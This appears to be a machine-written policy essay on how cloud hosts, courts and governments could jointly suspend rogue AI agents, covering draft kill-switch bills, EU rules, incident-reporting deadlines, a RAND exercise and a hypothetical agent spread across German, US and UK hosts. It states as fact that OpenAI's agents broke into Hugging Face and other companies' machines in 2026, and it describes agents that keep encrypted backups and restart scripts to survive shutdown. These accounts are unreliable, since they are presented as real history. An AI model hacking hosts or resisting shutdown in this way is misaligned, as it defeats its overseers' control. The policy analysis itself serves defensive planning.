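The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. A lawyer could argue that breaking into another company was no longer testing, but Congress would do better to say so in the bill, which was still in committee in late November.

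Other proposals have similar limits. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that focuses on models and their developers. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for identifying agents and revoking their access. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Senate blocked a separate shutdown bill in September.

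Bill Gates told NBC that AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and that lawmakers should require monitoring. OpenAI's agents did take over other companies' machines in July, but OpenAI could still stop them, and better monitoring would probably have helped sooner. This is a good argument for monitoring, but monitoring doesn't help a host that has already found an agent its developer can't stop.

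Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce serious risks, restrict the model's availability or recall it. A recall can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, and the Act excludes much of the research and testing done before a model goes on sale.

EU rules on hosts are more useful for closing an account. The Digital Services Act covers cloud hosts and sets a common form for orders against illegal content, but the power to issue an order must come from another EU or national law. A host that knows about illegal content or activity can lose its protection from liability if it doesn't act promptly. When a host suspends a customer for breaking the law or the host's terms, it must generally give reasons by the time the suspension takes effect, so it doesn't have to warn an agent beforehand.

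### What incident reports add

A government can't order a suspension if it doesn't know about the agent. California's law gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours. A report under either law doesn't order a suspension, and neither law requires a GPU host to report a customer's agent.

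If an agent's accounts doubled every five or six days, as in the earlier model, their number would grow by about half in 72 hours and multiply six to eight times in 15 days. New York's deadline is therefore much more useful, but it is still too long to wait before starting a joint suspension.

In the Medicare case, a 72-hour deadline would have expired by 15 August and a 15-day deadline by 27 August, both well before OpenAI emailed the Australian agency. But the breach may not have counted as a critical safety incident, since California's definition of loss of control requires death or injury. Even if it had, the report would have gone to a California state office rather than to Australia.

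The EU has shorter deadlines for some companies. Its voluntary code for AI developers gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. Its cybersecurity rules give cloud hosts 24 hours to send an early warning of a significant incident affecting their services. A joint scheme could ask members to send each other the same warning when they send it to the government.

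### Acting before anyone knows who did it

Officials may hesitate because they don't know whether a person, a foreign state or a rogue agent is responsible. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) tested this at RAND, a research organisation, with four two-hour exercises that had 50 places for players. The players took the roles of senior US security officials. In the first half they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who had launched it.

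If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. They couldn't easily do both, so they badly wanted to know who had done it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled agents had caused the attack and were now spreading worldwide.

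The researchers wrote that week's delay into the scenario, so it isn't evidence of how long a real investigation would take. But the players identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. A short hold on an account is a much smaller step of the same kind. If a rented machine is breaking into a hospital's network, the host can pause it without knowing whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI agent.

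Players in all four exercises thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down particular systems, as opposed to everything at once, and would need companies' help. Private hosts can already suspend individual accounts on their own services, which is a strong reason to let them decide first.

### One agent, three countries

Suppose Alder is in Germany, Birch in the United States and a third host, Cedar, in the UK. At nine on Monday morning, Alder finds an agent guessing a German hospital's passwords. The agent runs its model at Birch and keeps an encrypted backup at Cedar, with a script that can restart it.

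An American court can't simply order Cedar to act. Microsoft faced this problem in January 2026 with RedVDS, a service that rented virtual computers to criminals. A British company hosted the infrastructure, so Microsoft obtained separate orders in Florida and the UK, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals*. Euronews (2026) reports that German and European police seized servers in the same operation.

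Suppose German police are ready on Monday afternoon, an American court grants its order on Tuesday evening and a British court grants its order at noon on Thursday. If each host acts as soon as its own order arrives, Cedar's script can restart the model elsewhere after Birch suspends it. Waiting until Thursday so that all the hosts can act together would let the attack continue for nearly three more days.

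The hosts do much better if they all place a hold under their own terms at one o'clock on Monday. Alder has logs of the attack, and Birch can see its machine sending instructions to Alder's. Cedar has the weakest evidence, only an encrypted file and a matching login key, but its account matters most because the file is a backup that could bring the agent back if released.

A 24-hour hold would end before either court had acted, but a 72-hour hold would last until one o'clock on Thursday, just long enough for both orders to arrive. If Cedar refused to take part and no local court would help, Alder and Birch could only suspend their own accounts and block traffic from Cedar's machine.

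### Triggers, holds and review

The hosts in this example could act on Monday only if they had already agreed what would justify a hold. Somani and colleagues found that AI companies' published safety frameworks differ on how to escalate a risk and lack a clear threshold for an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes escalating immediately when a developer loses control of a model or someone copies out its weights, even before anyone has confirmed harm, on the grounds that the time to intervene is short and no single organisation can see everything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a more gradual scale of five warning levels, which starts at normal operation and rises as warning signs move from research into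 real use. Providers could use such levels to decide when to prepare, but a host still needs a simple test for when to place a hold.

One workable rule would allow a hold after a confirmed break-in, or after the developer had tried to stop a copy and failed. The host would also need a strong match to one of its accounts. The decision could then pass through three stages:

| Stage | Who decides | Time limit |
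|---|---|---|
| First hold | Each host | 24 hours |
| Extension based on other hosts' evidence | The host, with an independent reviewer's approval | 72 hours from the start |
| Longer suspension | The host on its own evidence, or a court | Regular review, or the date in the court's order |

The reviewer could end a hold but never order one, which would make the scheme look less like a boycott. The reviewer should have technical staff on call and no financial ties to a host or AI developer. A host that found strong evidence in its own records could continue a suspension without the reviewer, as it can today.

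Customers also need somewhere to appeal. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. DHS would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would have 60 days to ask a court to review the order, but the bill gives its suspended customers no appeal of their own and no compensation.

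A joint scheme could let a customer file one appeal against holds at several hosts, and could promise an answer within a day. A rogue agent might appeal too, so the reviewer should confirm who is appealing through a contact that a host had before the incident. If the reviewer ends a hold, all the hosts should receive the reason.

US courts normally require anyone seeking an emergency order to put up money to cover losses if the order proves wrong, but this protects the parties in the case more clearly than other customers. A compensation fund like the one in the earlier calculation could cover those customers, although a 24-hour hold would cost it four times as much as a six-hour one. A government that orders a suspension should pay the compensation, because otherwise it would have little financial reason to be careful.

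### Private or state control?

Critics of private control can point to Spamhaus, which was accountable mainly to its users when Latvian networks wanted to appeal. Cloud companies could also favour their own AI businesses or keep serving a profitable customer. Review and compensation reduce these problems, but companies would still make decisions that affect people who never voted for them and may have no other host.

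State control has a clearer legal basis, but a government that can disconnect accounts at every host could use that power against journalists or political opponents by calling them security threats. Players in two of RAND's exercises worried about civil rights when they discussed building shutdown switches into many products. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) support much broader powers to halt dangerous AI, but acknowledge that these would greatly expand government authority. They argue that waiting until dangerous systems have spread could require even more intrusive measures, such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid.

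It seems best to let hosts place the first hold and to require a court's approval before a government can force a host that refuses. In an emergency that threatens lives, a government might need to act first and go to court afterwards. German prosecutors can seize evidence this way when delay would be dangerous, and are generally supposed to seek a court's confirmation within three days if the owner objects. A similar limit for accounts would give a government time to stop an attack without letting it keep a customer offline indefinitely without a court's approval.
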